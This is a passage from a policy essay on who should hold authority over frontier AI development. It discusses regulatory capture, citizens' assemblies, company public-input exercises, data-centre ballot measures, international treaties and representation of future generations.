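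Even a competent regulator may serve the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the AI laws of New York and Illinois, so they would be less resistant to a federal law on the same model. Legislators have reason to consult the companies, which know things nobody else does, but they also need advisers who can tell them when the companies are wrong. Longtermist researchers can be useful in that role, although many have friends at the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also setting up a standards body for advanced AI, modelled on the one American stockbrokers run for themselves. Austin points out that a federal agency supervises the stockbrokers' body, but nothing similar would supervise the new one.

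Rost draws on studies of central banks, courts and regulators to explain when a democracy can safely hand power to unelected people. The legislature must be able to monitor these people, judge their performance and take the power back. A regulator under the FRONTIER Act would meet these conditions if Congress paid attention. The companies' standards body would not meet them, because Congress would not have granted its power and so could not take it back.

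### Asking the public first

The Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk group that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 133,000 people have signed it, according to Rost.

In the statement, longtermists clearly ask for public authority instead of claiming it themselves, which answers much of Sankar's objection. The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists agreed or that the public approved. Scientists are nowhere near agreement, as the 2024 survey of AI researchers showed, so the ban could last a very long time, and a fairly small group of dissenting scientists might be able to prolong it. Its supporters would reply that the people who want to build such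 a machine should have to persuade everyone else, which is reasonable if the danger is as great as they think. The signatures add little to this argument, because the signatories chose themselves and make up only about one in 60,000 people worldwide.

A citizens' assembly is a better way to find out what people would accept after thinking about it. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, let them question experts with opposing views, and ask them for recommendations. Estlund would probably approve of experts giving evidence to a body of non-experts. Cremer and Kemp want such assemblies to judge policies on existential risk. A few governments have tried assemblies, and AI companies have run their own public input exercises, which usually involve more people but go into much less depth.

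| Exercise | Participants | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 citizens and a chair | Five weekends of evidence and debate | Led to the 2018 referendum that allowed legal abortion |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 60 citizens | Three weekends | Advice to the government |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed rules for an AI and voted on them online | An experimental model, and later one principle in Claude's instructions |
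| Meta's forum on AI chatbots, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | Online discussion in small groups | Advice to the company |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | Compared and ranked AI answers | Some changes to its published rules |

The companies asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should train a more powerful model or how much risk of disaster it could impose on others. The companies also chose the questions and could ignore the answers. The principles that Anthropic's participants wrote and approved overlapped by only about half with the company's own list, yet just one of their ideas made it into the product. These exercises may well improve a chatbot, but they give the public no authority over the company.

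The Irish assembly mattered because elected politicians took up its recommendations and every voter then had a say. The process took about 18 months from the first meeting on abortion to the referendum, which is slow compared with AI development but faster than passing many laws. In France, President Macron promised the 150 citizens in a climate assembly that he would pass on their proposals "without a filter", but the government later dropped or weakened many of them. Whoever chooses the expert witnesses can also steer an assembly, so companies and longtermist donors should have no part in choosing them.

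American voters have already exercised some direct control. In November they passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike a petition or a survey, these measures bind companies. But they are a crude way to govern AI, because a data centre that one town rejects can be built in another, and many voters were thinking about electricity bills.

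### The other 96 per cent

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so even a well-drafted and thoroughly debated act of Congress would lack a mandate from nearly all the people a catastrophe would kill. Rost mentions researchers who conclude that nobody should build superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity. If that means every person's consent, one objector could block the technology forever. In practice, governments would have to consent on their citizens' behalf, and many of those citizens cannot vote their government out. An international agreement would therefore have the nominal consent of far more people than an act of Congress, but in many countries that consent would be weaker.

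Existing international bodies can advise on AI but cannot restrict the companies developing it. This is true of the scientific panel of 40 experts and the regular dialogue between governments that the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up in August 2025. The European Union has more power within its own market, where the AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. Europeans therefore have a say over what American companies sell them, but not over what those companies train and use at home.

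MIRI has called for an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, with governments monitoring the large chip clusters that training requires. Tech executives urged the United Nations to act in September 2026, according to Barrett, and Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords had debated a moratorium earlier that year. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. His government's fear that China would cheat or continue is the strongest objection to any national halt, since a country that stopped alone might give up its lead without making anyone safer.

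Rivals have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they could have built. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors to check declared sites. Syria joined and was later caught using chemical weapons, so inspection does not guarantee compliance. AI would be harder to police in some ways, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. A treaty could make each country's restraint depend on the others', so that no government had to stop alone. That would answer the objection about rivalry only if each side could detect cheating in time to respond.

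Future people have no vote in any of these arrangements, and longtermists are right to call this a defect. As a modest remedy, Wales passed a law in 2015 creating a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but cannot veto decisions. Ministers appoint the commissioner, and the Welsh parliament can amend the law. A similar office for AI could demand that a regulator explain how it had weighed the risk of extinction. Longtermist organisations could submit evidence to the office like anyone else, and the public would know whom to hold responsible if it gave their views too much weight.
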